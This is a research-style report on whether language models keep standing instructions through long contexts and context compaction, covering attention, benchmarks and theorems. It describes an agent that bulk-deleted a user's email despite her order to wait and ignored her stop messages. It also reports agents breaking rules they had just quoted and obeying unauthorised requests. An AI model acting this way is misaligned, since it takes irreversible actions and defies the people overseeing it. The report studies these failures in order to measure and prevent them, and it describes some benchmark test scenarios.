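# How reliably language models retain information in their context windows, and what can be guaranteed

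## What it means for a model to retain an instruction

A large language model writes its output one small piece at a time, basing each piece only on its trained parameters and the text in its context window. That text includes the conversation so far and any documents and tool results that the surrounding software has added. Users and developers often include instructions meant to apply for a whole session, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". Researchers who study retention examine whether such an instruction still governs the model's behaviour after much more text has been added, and how far this can be guaranteed.

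An incident in February 2026 made the question familiar outside the research literature. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on its user's computer. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she recalls telling the agent to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email in bulk. She typed "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything" from her phone, but the agent continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on to shut it down.

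Yue said that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". Compaction replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary or selection when the window fills up. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a test inbox, which is consistent with Yue's explanation.

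The explanation that the agent lost Yue's instruction is still her own account. In follow-up posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but might have missed one. The lost instruction also can't explain why her stop messages had no effect, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model until its run of commands had finished. The agent later produced an apology admitting that it had broken her rule, but this is poor evidence of what went wrong because the model generated it with her complaint already in its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, have since reproduced the pattern in a laboratory inbox, which makes her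 explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

Yue gave the agent a standing instruction, one that applies to all later turns of a session. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) use a restaurant search to distinguish standing instructions from one-off requests. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a one-off request, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" stays in force until the user changes or withdraws it. Wang and colleagues add that removing a standing instruction leaves the main task intact. This matters a good deal for compaction, because a summary can shorten "Clean up the inbox, but ask me first" to "Clean up the inbox" and still read as complete.

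### Tokens, attention and the cache

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the context window holds a limited number of them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, or roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens, which is about 400 to 650 tokens a page. Standing instructions can appear in a file like these, in a user's message, or in the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation.

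At every token position, and at each of its layers, the model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers. The mechanism that lets one position use information from another is attention. From the hidden state at the current position the model computes a vector called a query. From each position it can look back to, it computes a key and a value. The score $s_i$ of token $i$ is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

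$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, and passes the sum into the next hidden state. It does this at every layer, in many parallel units called attention heads.

Suppose one relevant token, part of an instruction, has a score of 2 and three other tokens each have a score of 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the relevant token gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or 0.71, and the others get about 0.10 each. The logit margin, meaning the lead of the relevant token's raw score over the others, is 2. If one of the other three tokens also had a score of 2, the relevant token's weight would drop to 0.44. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of −6 to the original four would lower it only to 0.57. A single token with a close score can therefore reduce the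 weight more than a thousand tokens of unrelated text. But the thousand tokens still lower the weight, and how low such text scores in a trained model has to be measured.

In the models discussed here, a hidden state can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Later text therefore never changes the keys and values of text already processed, so the software can store them for reuse in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that, for most models, it is larger than the model's parameters once the context reaches a million tokens. An instruction's entries do not change while they are in the cache, but the share of attention they get can shrink.

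Compaction, by contrast, removes the entries altogether. In the usual arrangement, as Wang and colleagues describe it, when the history reaches a set fraction of the window's limit, a compactor (often a language model prompted for a summary) takes the history as input, and its output replaces the original. Compaction prompts typically ask for objectives, working state and next steps. If the summary omits the standing instruction, the model can't attend to it, because its keys and values are no longer there.

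### Four places where an instruction can fail

**The instruction's text leaves the window.** This is the failure Yue described. The instruction is not retained, in the sense that its content is no longer present in what the model works from. A model more reliable at following instructions would not help unless it could guess the missing rule. Fixing this requires either protecting the instruction from the compactor or re-inserting its exact wording afterwards.

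**The instruction is present but gets too little attention.** Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving a secret code in contexts of varying content and asked five small open models for the code. Liu tracked the eight attention heads that put the most weight on the sentence when nothing surrounded it. Those heads gave it 0.51 to 0.77 of their weight when it was alone, depending on the model, but only 0.17 to 0.31 once similar sentences filled the window. The models did worse when the sentence kept less weight. Attention therefore predicts performance well, but Liu did not manipulate it directly, so it has not been shown to be the cause. *LongGuard* (2026) found a similar decline in guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. In those models, the unsafe passage lost attention as harmless text grew around it.

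**A model can attend to an instruction without following it.** *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer open model, on questions with one obvious answer that it was forbidden to use, such as "What is the capital of France? Do not say 'Paris'." Among the questions where the forbidden word was most tempting, attention to its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it kept it. The two groups separated only from layer 22 on, and by the last layer the forbidden word had a probability of 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and one narrow kind of prohibition. Other demands of a task can also compete with an instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models followed a conspicuous instruction in a fixed position less often as the rest of the task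 became more demanding.

**The model understands the instruction but does not obey it.** The usual test is whether the model states the rule correctly and then breaks it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. Of the violations, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context, and in 89% of a judged sample the agent had first written the rule down in its reasoning. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) asked the model to restate its constraints in a side branch of the conversation, so that its answer would not enter the main task. Kruthof points out that the constraints were still in the context window, so a correct restatement shows that the model could read them, not that it remembered them.

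The line between these last two is not sharp, because a rule that an agent writes down and then breaks has also failed, inside the network, to change the output. In the office cases, however, the model's own words are visible evidence that the rule reached it. Putting the rule back into the window therefore does little for an agent that has just quoted it, though a reminder at the right moment might still help. Retention and compliance (whether the output or action obeys the instruction) also need separate measurements throughout for this reason.

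### What counts as noise

Noise is any text in the context window other than the instruction or fact that matters. Different kinds of noise have very different effects, and studies that report a loss "from long context" often mix several of them.

Irrelevant noise has nothing to do with the needed information. Liu used random numbers, random words and one repeated sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used unrelated documents and other people's chat histories. Confusable noise resembles the needed information without contradicting it. If the needed sentence gives the secret code of the river, a sentence giving the secret code of the mountain is confusable. So is last month's "ask me before archiving" rule when the current rule concerns deletion. Misleading noise points to a wrong answer or action. Examples are a different code for the same river and an email in the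 inbox that reads "go ahead and clear everything". In Panavas and colleagues' company simulations, a plausible request from someone without the authority to make it repeatedly led agents to override the handbook.

A distractor is noise close enough to the needed information to compete with it, so most confusable and misleading text qualifies. Text can resemble the needed information in several ways. Two records can share a template but have quite different names, or the reverse, so Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, varied the topic, the sentence format and the similarity of names separately while holding length fixed. A user's genuine change of mind is not noise. If Yue had written "fine, delete them now", the model should have followed that later instruction.

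### Three kinds of guarantee

In this report, a guarantee is a statement that retention or compliance meets a stated level whenever the listed assumptions hold. Most of the disagreement is about the assumptions.

A theorem can prove something about a simplified mathematical model of the system. Ghaffari and colleagues assume a single decisive item whose attention score has a fixed ceiling, plus distractors whose scores are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that accuracy must then fall to a base rate as the number of distractors increases, unless the item's margin keeps growing. The proof is exact, but real attention scores are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, and the paper presents the result as a diagnostic, not a calibrated forecast for any particular model. A theorem guaranteeing that a model retains an instruction would also rest on assumptions that real models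 don't fully meet.

Software can enforce an invariant, a condition that holds at every step whatever the model outputs. For example, a mail program could refuse every delete command that lacks a confirmation click from the user. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model's attention works, but the check must cover every route to the forbidden result. Yue's agent was typing commands into a terminal, so a confirmation button in the mail app would not have stopped it if the terminal reached the mailbox some other way. Software can also enforce a weaker invariant, that the instruction's exact text is in the window before each step. This ensures that the instruction is retained, but not that the model follows it.

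Tests can support a statistical bound on a model's failure rate. In the laboratory inbox of Wang and colleagues, none of 100 sessions contained a deletion before compaction. If those sessions were independent, the true rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence. However, the sessions combined 20 random seeds with five different messages that came only after compaction. If sessions with the same seed were identical until then, there were only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 14%. Either bound applies only to that model, inbox and prompt. Yue's weeks with the test inbox gave her similarly limited evidence.

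### Three views of the problem

One view is that models retain whatever stays in their context window. An instruction's stored keys and values do not decay, and a capable model can find them among a lot of unrelated text. On this view, the engineering problem is mostly to stop other software from removing the text.

Others hold that retention must weaken as context grows. Attention weights add up to one, and each new passage may contain something that scores higher than the instruction. On this view, a scoring margin that is large enough in a short session will eventually be too small in a long one, unless something limits how many passages score close to the instruction.

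The remaining view is that reliability has to be built outside the model. A model could retain an instruction perfectly and still disobey it, so a guarantee should come from software that preserves the instruction's text and blocks any action the instruction forbids.

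## How retention and recovery are measured

Researchers can check whether a model still has an instruction by asking the model for it, reading the summary that replaced the conversation, or watching what the agent does next. The same session can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a retention figure is hard to interpret without knowing which check produced it.

### Finding a fact on request

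The needle-in-a-haystack test became popular in 2023. The tester hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Repeating this at different positions and lengths gives a curve of retrieval accuracy against context length. Leading models soon scored close to 100%. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Many people had taken the high needle-test scores to mean that models handled long inputs evenly.

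The original test is easy partly because the hidden sentence looks nothing like the text around it. Multi-item tests fill the window with text that is easy to confuse with the target. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes one such test, MRCR, in which the model reads a long synthetic conversation containing a repeated request and has to retrieve one specific instance, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject.

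Scores on the eight-item version near one million tokens rose quickly during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% and GPT-5.4 at 36.6%. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Google runs its own version of the test, so its figures can't be ranked against OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports an average of 91.8% at 128,000 tokens but 54.0% at one million, so a good score at the shorter length doesn't guarantee one at the longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports an average of 97.0% at 128,000 tokens.

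GPT-6 Astra's score strongly supports the view that models retain whatever stays in the window, at least when someone asks for it. But in a retrieval test the model learns from the question what to look for, while an agent about to delete an email has to recall what the user said about deletion without being asked. Retrieval tests also don't require models to combine much information. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, where models have to draw conclusions from long, fragmented medical records, GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7% of the time and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9%. Some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's retrieval and *MLCR-AA* scores must come from the difficulty of the medical material, but the pass rate doesn't show how much.

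### Reading the summary

After compaction, a researcher can check whether the new text still contains the instruction. Wang and colleagues score each summary 1 if it contains the user's rule as a stated instruction and 0 if it does not, and call the average the retention rate. The scorer is a language model, GPT-5.4, which is prompted to accept paraphrases, reject "vague thematic similarity", and ignore whether the assistant obeyed.

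This measure is good at detecting that an instruction has left the context window, but it can't predict what the agent will do. In the laboratory inbox, 75 of the 100 sessions resumed from a summary that omitted the user's rule, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those 75. It also deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule remained.

The scores are only as good as the judge. A human annotator who had not seen GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with it on all 50 summaries in a sample, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with it on 98.5% of 1,985. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two judges who nearly always answer "not retained" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

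$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its usual mix of verdicts at random. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.926 for the two models. Working backwards from their figures gives a $p_e$ of about 0.80, meaning random verdicts would have produced 80% agreement. The judges agreed far more often than that, and this retention measure looks sound.

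Judges were less consistent in a similar study. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and had three models judge whether each policy survived in 81 compacted contexts. Pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of the contexts. One judge answered "dropped" every time, which makes it useless for measurement. The majority verdict was "dropped" in 63 of the 81 cases, so a judge could match the majority 78% of the time by always giving that answer.

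Because one judge always votes "dropped", a policy counts as surviving only if both of the other judges say it survived. Even so, agents broke none of the 18 policies counted as surviving and 40% of the others. Chen's link between losing a policy and breaking it is therefore better supported than any exact figure for how many policies were lost.

Chen also tried a keyword check, which looks for characteristic words from the policy. It agreed with the main language-model judge on 83% of episodes. Answering "dropped" every time would have scored almost as well, at 78%, because the judge had marked 315 of 405 contexts as "dropped". A keyword check can miss a paraphrase, and it can count a rule as kept when the summary mentions it only to say that it no longer applies. It works much better when the rule is about specific characters in the text, such as a ban on bullet points.

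### Compliance needs a baseline

Wang and colleagues measure compliance mainly with multiple-choice probes. Under one rule, the assistant must show the user any message and wait for approval before sending it. The probe is the request "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", and the model chooses between showing a draft and sending the email. The answers are easy to score, but a model that chooses the right description of an action may not take that action.

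Chen has the agent issue a tool call, and a program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as an email recipient outside the company's domain. No judge has to interpret the agent's words, and an agent that promises to obey but sends the email still fails. The check can miss violations because the program finds only the effects its author specified, and Chen's scenarios end after a single call.

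Either way, a compliance rate is hard to interpret alone, since a model often does what a rule requires without having seen the rule. Chen's measure is the rise in violations on the same request caused by compaction:

$$\Delta = v(\text{compacted history},\, r) - v(\text{full history},\, r)$$

where $v$ is the probability that the agent violates the policy when it receives request $r$. Across seven models the rate went from 0% to 30%, a rise of 30 percentage points. Agents that had never seen the policy violated it 47% of the time. The policy had thus been preventing 47 points' worth of violations, and compaction undid 30 of them, or nearly two thirds. The choice of tasks matters just as much. Compaction caused no rise at all on a request to disclose a customer's social security number, which the models tend to refuse anyway. A benchmark made up of such requests would report perfect retention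 even if every summary dropped the policy.

Effective retention, the measure Wang and colleagues use, builds the baseline into the formula:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{upper}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $c$ is a compliance rate. The baseline $c_{\text{none}}$ comes from the full history without the rule. For the upper bound $c_{\text{upper}}$, the researchers place the rule after the summary, immediately before the probe. A value of 1 means that the compacted context works as well as a fresh reminder, and 0 means that it works no better than never having stated the rule.

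The numbers for the worked case in the appendix come from recorded tool-using sessions of about 100,000 tokens, with the rule in the first user message. The open model gpt-oss-120b writes the summaries using OpenClaw's compaction prompt and also answers the probes.

| What the model sees before the probe | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46.1% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 60.7% |
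| Full history with the rule | 65.1% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.4% |

Effective retention is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. The judge found the rule in 36.3% of the same summaries. The same compactor on the same histories therefore scores 61% on compliance, 36% on the judge's measure and 28% on effective retention. Quoting only the compliance rate would make the compactor look twice as good as it is.

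The third row of the table shows that the full history, with the rule still in it, scores only (65.1 − 46.1) / 52.3, or 36%, on the same scale. Most of the shortfall from the upper bound was therefore there before anything was summarised. Measured against the full history instead, the summaries preserved 14.6 of the 19.0 points that the rule had been worth, or 77%. The 28% compares the summaries with a fresh reminder, whereas the 77% isolates the effect of compaction. This difference matters for the dispute between the views because, for this model, much of the low effective retention reflects weak use of text that never left the window.

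The baseline is also flawed. One of the compactors keeps only the five most recent turns. On a set of long research sessions, it retained none of the rules, as expected since the rule came at the start, yet its effective retention was 6.3%. Shortening the history had evidently changed the model's answers by itself. A fairer baseline would be a summary of a history that never contained the rule. Wang and colleagues already had such summaries, since they used them to build the upper bound.

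They also tested whether the multiple-choice format mattered by letting the model respond freely or call tools under six of the rules. Compliance without the rule was 27.8%, compared with 43.3% for the same six rules in multiple choice, and effective retention was 5.5%, compared with 11.2%. A judge labelled some of the responses as having too little information to score. Depending on how those are counted, the 5.5% could be anywhere from −9.4% to 8.5%, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Little of the rule's effect survived in either format, and an effective retention of a few percent is not reliable evidence that any of it did.

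No baseline exists for the 126 constraints that Wang and colleagues found in real GitHub issues (requests and bug reports on a software-hosting site), because the recorded coding sessions were all produced with the constraint in view. Deleting its text afterwards would not remove its influence on the agent's earlier work. When a compressor that shortens text by dropping tokens kept 0.8% of these constraints, the model still chose the compliant answer 80.2% of the time. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of that compliance was due to the constraint, so the researchers rightly report no effective retention figure for this set.

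### The turn at which compliance falls to half

The measures above give a rate at one point in a session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tries to state how long an instruction lasts. The agent reads a file of formatting rules at turn 2 of a scripted debugging session. At a chosen later turn the user asks for a long incident report, and a program checks it by string matching. Safe Turn Depth is the turn at which compliance with a rule crosses 50%, found by drawing a straight line between two tested turns:

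$$\text{STD} = t_k + \frac{c_k - 0.5}{c_k - c_{k+1}}\,(t_{k+1} - t_k)$$

where $t_k$ is the last tested turn with compliance $c_k$ above 50%, and $t_{k+1}$ is the first below it. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 53% of runs at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. Its Safe Turn Depth is 10 + (0.03 / 0.16) × 3, or 10.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7, which is a wide range for a number meant to set session limits.

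"Safe" is a poor name for a point at which the model breaks the rule half the time. A user who has forbidden deletions would want to know the turn at which compliance drops below about 99%. The usual 30 runs per turn here are far too few to find it.

Reducing a curve to the point where it crosses 50% also fails when the curve never crosses it. Gamage defines Safe Turn Depth for sessions in which 20 extra tool descriptions add roughly 10,000 tokens. In those sessions Qwen 3.5 obeyed the bullet-point rule in 10% of runs at turn 5, the earliest tested, so it has no Safe Turn Depth. The published value of 7.1 fits only the sessions without the extra descriptions, where compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% at turn 10. Nemotron Super 120B never exceeded 43% with the extra descriptions, yet Gamage lists it as "> 25", the value reserved for models that never drop below half. Anyone choosing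 a model by this number would prefer Nemotron to Mistral for the wrong reason. Reporting the full curve avoids these problems. It should probably be plotted against tokens, since Gamage found that token count predicted failures and turn number added almost no predictive power.

### Similarity between a stored and a recovered vector

Some proposals store an instruction as a vector and recover it later. There is then no text to judge, and the usual measure of recovery fidelity (how closely the retrieved content matches what was stored) is cosine similarity. For a stored vector $u$ and a recovered vector $v$ it is

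$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

that is, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates will usually land within about 0.03 of zero, so a similarity of 0.7 is very strong evidence that something of the original came back.

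Cosine similarity measures how closely the recovered vector's direction matches the stored vector's. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the instruction survived or that the model will comply 70% of the time. Suppose a stored vector has two coordinates, one for the topic of deleting email and one for the prohibition, and its value is (1, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.71 whether recovery returns (1, 0), which keeps only the topic, or (0, 1), which keeps only the prohibition. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates that rarely divide up so neatly, but the score still doesn't show which part was lost. It also ignores length, so a recovered vector that points in the right direction but has shrunk to a hundredth of its size still scores 1, even if it is now too weak to influence the model.

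Compliance, by contrast, is a frequency over many requests, and its baseline is well above zero. A system with a cosine similarity of 0.7 might obey every time, if enough of the instruction survives to tip each decision, or it might obey no more often than a model that never saw the rule. An average of 0.7 can also hide a mixture of near-perfect recoveries and near-total failures. Cosine similarity is much better suited to ranking, where only the order of the scores matters. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it to pick conversations on related topics when they assemble long test histories. Turning a similarity into a claim about behaviour requires giving the model the recovered vector and comparing its compliance with the no-instruction baseline.

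## Whether the model's internal state keeps the prompt

A model's hidden states might lose information from an instruction, as summaries and stored vectors can, even while the instruction's text stays in the window. Two theorems bear on this, and they seem at first to contradict each other. The first is that different prompts almost surely leave a transformer (the attention-based design described above) in different hidden states. The second is that the difference a prompt makes to the hidden state must shrink towards zero as more text follows it.

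### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, make the strongest case that no information disappears. They consider the hidden state at the last token, after the last layer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that one vector. Call it $r(s;\theta)$ for a prompt $s$ and parameters $\theta$. They prove that after any finite number $T$ of training steps

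$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for every pair of prompts that fit in the window, with probability one over the random parameters that training started from. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

Suppose Yue's agent had read the same inbox twice, once with her rule at the start and once without it. If everything had fit in the context window, the model's two final internal states would have differed, no matter how many emails came after the rule.

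There were good reasons to expect the model's internal state to lose information about the prompt. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation rescales each hidden state to a standard length, discarding its original length. Either operation can produce the same output from different inputs.

The proof gets around this by fixing two prompts and treating the squared distance between their final states as a function $h(\theta)$ of the parameters. The network consists of smooth operations such as sums, products, exponentials and division by positive numbers, so $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To prove that the two states differ for almost all parameter settings, it is therefore enough to find one setting at which they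 differ.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give two different prompts different internal states. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off every layer and give the two tokens different input vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier on, they set one attention head so that the last position puts nearly all its attention weight on the first position where the prompts differ. Random initialisation then has zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. A finite vocabulary and a finite window allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but almost never flattens it into a set with zero volume.

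The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a continuous distribution for the starting parameters, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It covers gradient descent in small batches, but developers usually train large models with adaptive variants such as Adam. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

As a check, the researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code. None of the about 5 billion pairs matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. With Gemma3-1B, this gave 343 billion pairs, and again none matched.

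These are weak tests of whether an early instruction survives. Randomly sampled prompts differ almost everywhere, including near the end, and the pairs in the exhaustive search differ in their last token. The relevant comparison for a standing instruction is between two long contexts that differ only in a sentence at the start. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that the smallest distances in GPT-2 levelled off with length instead of shrinking.

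### Recovering the text from the states

Nikolaou and colleagues also turn the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT runs the model on each of the three tokens and compares the results with the observed first state. Only "a" matches. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches the observed second state. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the number of trials is at most $T$ times the vocabulary size.

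In practice the algorithm needs to try far fewer candidates, because it uses gradients to choose which to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, whereas trying candidates in random order took over an hour. It also recovered 10-token prompts exactly from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

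Exact recovery from slightly wrong states is possible only while the error stays small. Let $\pi$ be the text recovered so far, $h_t(\pi v)$ the state at position $t$ if the next token is $v$, and $e_t$ the error in the observed state. SIPIT still succeeds if, at every position,

$$\lVert e_t \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\, \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h_t(\pi v) - h_t(\pi v') \rVert$$

The right-hand side is half the distance between the two closest candidates. If they are 0.02 apart and the error is below 0.01, the observed state is still nearer to the true candidate than to any other. With a larger error, a wrong candidate can be the nearest. The injectivity theorem guarantees that the smallest distance is above zero but doesn't establish how far above, so we can't use it to work out in advance how much error is tolerable.

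SIPIT also needs the states at every position. It reads each token from the state at the position where that token entered the network, so it recovers token 500 from the state at position 500. That is much easier than recovering token 1 from the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues note that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. SIPIT shows that the full set of states, which grows with the text, is enough to recover the prompt exactly. This matters a great deal for privacy, since anyone who obtains the stored states can recover the user's words. It is less informative about whether the model will use those words 100,000 tokens later.

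### What a memory of fixed size can hold

Mamba and similar state-space models use each new token to update a state of fixed size, instead of storing a key and a value for every token. They therefore need fewer computing resources to process long inputs. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that there is a limit to what anyone can recover from such a state.

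Suppose a text contains $n$ pairs, each linking a key to a value drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. After reading the text, the model receives one of the keys and must give its value. If the state occupies $q$ bits, it can carry at most $q$ bits of information about all the values together. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, getting one value right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ takes at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits. The values are independent, so these requirements add up, and the number of pairs that the model can recall is at most

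$$n^* \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

The limit on the number of pairs does not depend on the length of the text. For a two-layer Mamba model with a state of 65,536 bits, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 90% accuracy, each pair needs 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 bits, so the limit is 18,724 pairs.

Zhou proves that no model has all three properties of the "triangle", which are constant work per token, constant memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. However, the proof never uses the amount of work, since constant memory alone rules out growing recall. Zhou's example of a model with constant memory and growing recall avoids this limit by rereading the original text from storage that does not count as memory.

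Zhou tested the limit by training small models, mostly with two layers, on sequences of up to 64 tokens. At 64 tokens, an ordinary transformer recalled 16 pairs with at least 90% accuracy. Among the models with a fixed-size state, gated linear attention recalled 4 pairs, and Mamba and a simpler linear-attention model recalled 1 each. The fixed-size models stayed below 0.1% of their theoretical limits.

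These experiments used too few pairs to contradict the theorem. Every pair needs its own key, and the vocabulary has only 32 tokens. A 64-token sequence also holds at most 20 pairs in Zhou's format, far fewer than 18,724. Quadrupling Mamba's state at length 32 left its score at one pair, which suggests that the small models failed because of how they learned the task, not because their state was too small. The proof is sound without the experiments, but they do not show when a large fixed-memory model would reach its limit.

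A model with fixed memory can still keep a standing instruction within this limit. An instruction of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up about 340 bits, which is very little even for Zhou's toy state. But on a long enough text the model must discard some information, and it must do so before later text shows what matters. Whether it discards the instruction depends on its training.

The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, because its KV cache gains an entry with every token. Hybrid models fall in between because only their full attention layers have a growing cache. In a four-layer Mamba model, replacing one layer with attention raised recall from 1 pair to 7, and replacing two raised it to 10, the most Zhou tested at that length.

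The same counting shows that, at finite precision, the single last-token state in the injectivity theorem cannot be unique to every long prompt. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Counting only sensible texts, which are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, raises this limit but does not remove it. The theorem is consistent with the limit only because it assumes exact real numbers, which have infinitely many digits.

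On real hardware, one final state cannot identify every prompt that fits in a long window. The model can still access the prompt, though, because it can reread the original keys and values from the cache at the next token. The strongest form of the view that models retain whatever stays in the window therefore depends on the cache, and how much the cached prompt still influences the model remains an open question.

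### How the prompt's influence shrinks

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, bounds that influence. The name comes from physics, where black holes are said to have "no hair" because an outside observer can tell almost nothing about the matter that formed them.

The set-up isolates the prompt by holding everything after it fixed. Two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, come before the same continuation $c$. If the model wrote its own continuation, the two prompts would lead to different texts, and a difference in hidden states might only reflect the newer text. With a shared continuation, any remaining difference must come from the prompt. Xiang calls it the prompt offset, and its size at layer $l$ and the $t$-th token of the continuation is

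$$\delta_l(t) = \lVert h_l(x'c,\,t) - h_l(xc,\,t) \rVert$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state. Before the first layer the offset is zero, because the tokens of the continuation are the same in both runs.

The proof needs two conditions. First, attention scores must stay between $-B$ and $B$ for some fixed $B$. This holds automatically in the models that Xiang considers, because they normalise every hidden state before computing queries and keys, so the trained weights bound the scores. Second, every hidden state must have at least some minimum length before normalisation. Normalisation divides by that length, so it could turn a tiny difference between vectors close to zero into a large one. Xiang checked the second condition on sequences with up to 1,024 tokens of continuation. It held by a wide margin in two Pythia models and by a narrow one in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but these checks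 don't prove that it holds for every text.

**The dilution lemma.** Suppose a position can see $n$ tokens. In the softmax formula for a token's weight, the numerator is at most $e^{B}$ and the sum below it is at least $n e^{-B}$, so no weight exceeds $e^{2B}/n$. For a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $i$ more, this gives

$$\text{attention to the prompt} \le \frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+i}$$

If all scores were equal, a 30-token prompt would receive 3% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 0.003% in a million-token context.

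**The one-layer recursion.** The prompt can also act indirectly. A token early in the continuation reads the prompt, and later tokens read that token. Xiang calls this relay. Including it, the offset at each layer obeys

$$\delta_l(i) \le K_3\,\frac{P}{i} + K_2\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(i)$$

where $\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i)$ is the average offset, one layer down, over the first $i$ tokens of the continuation, and $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ depend on the model but not on the length of the text. The term with $K_3$ is what the position gets from reading the prompt directly. The average is relay, and the term with $K_1$ is the offset that this position already had one layer down.

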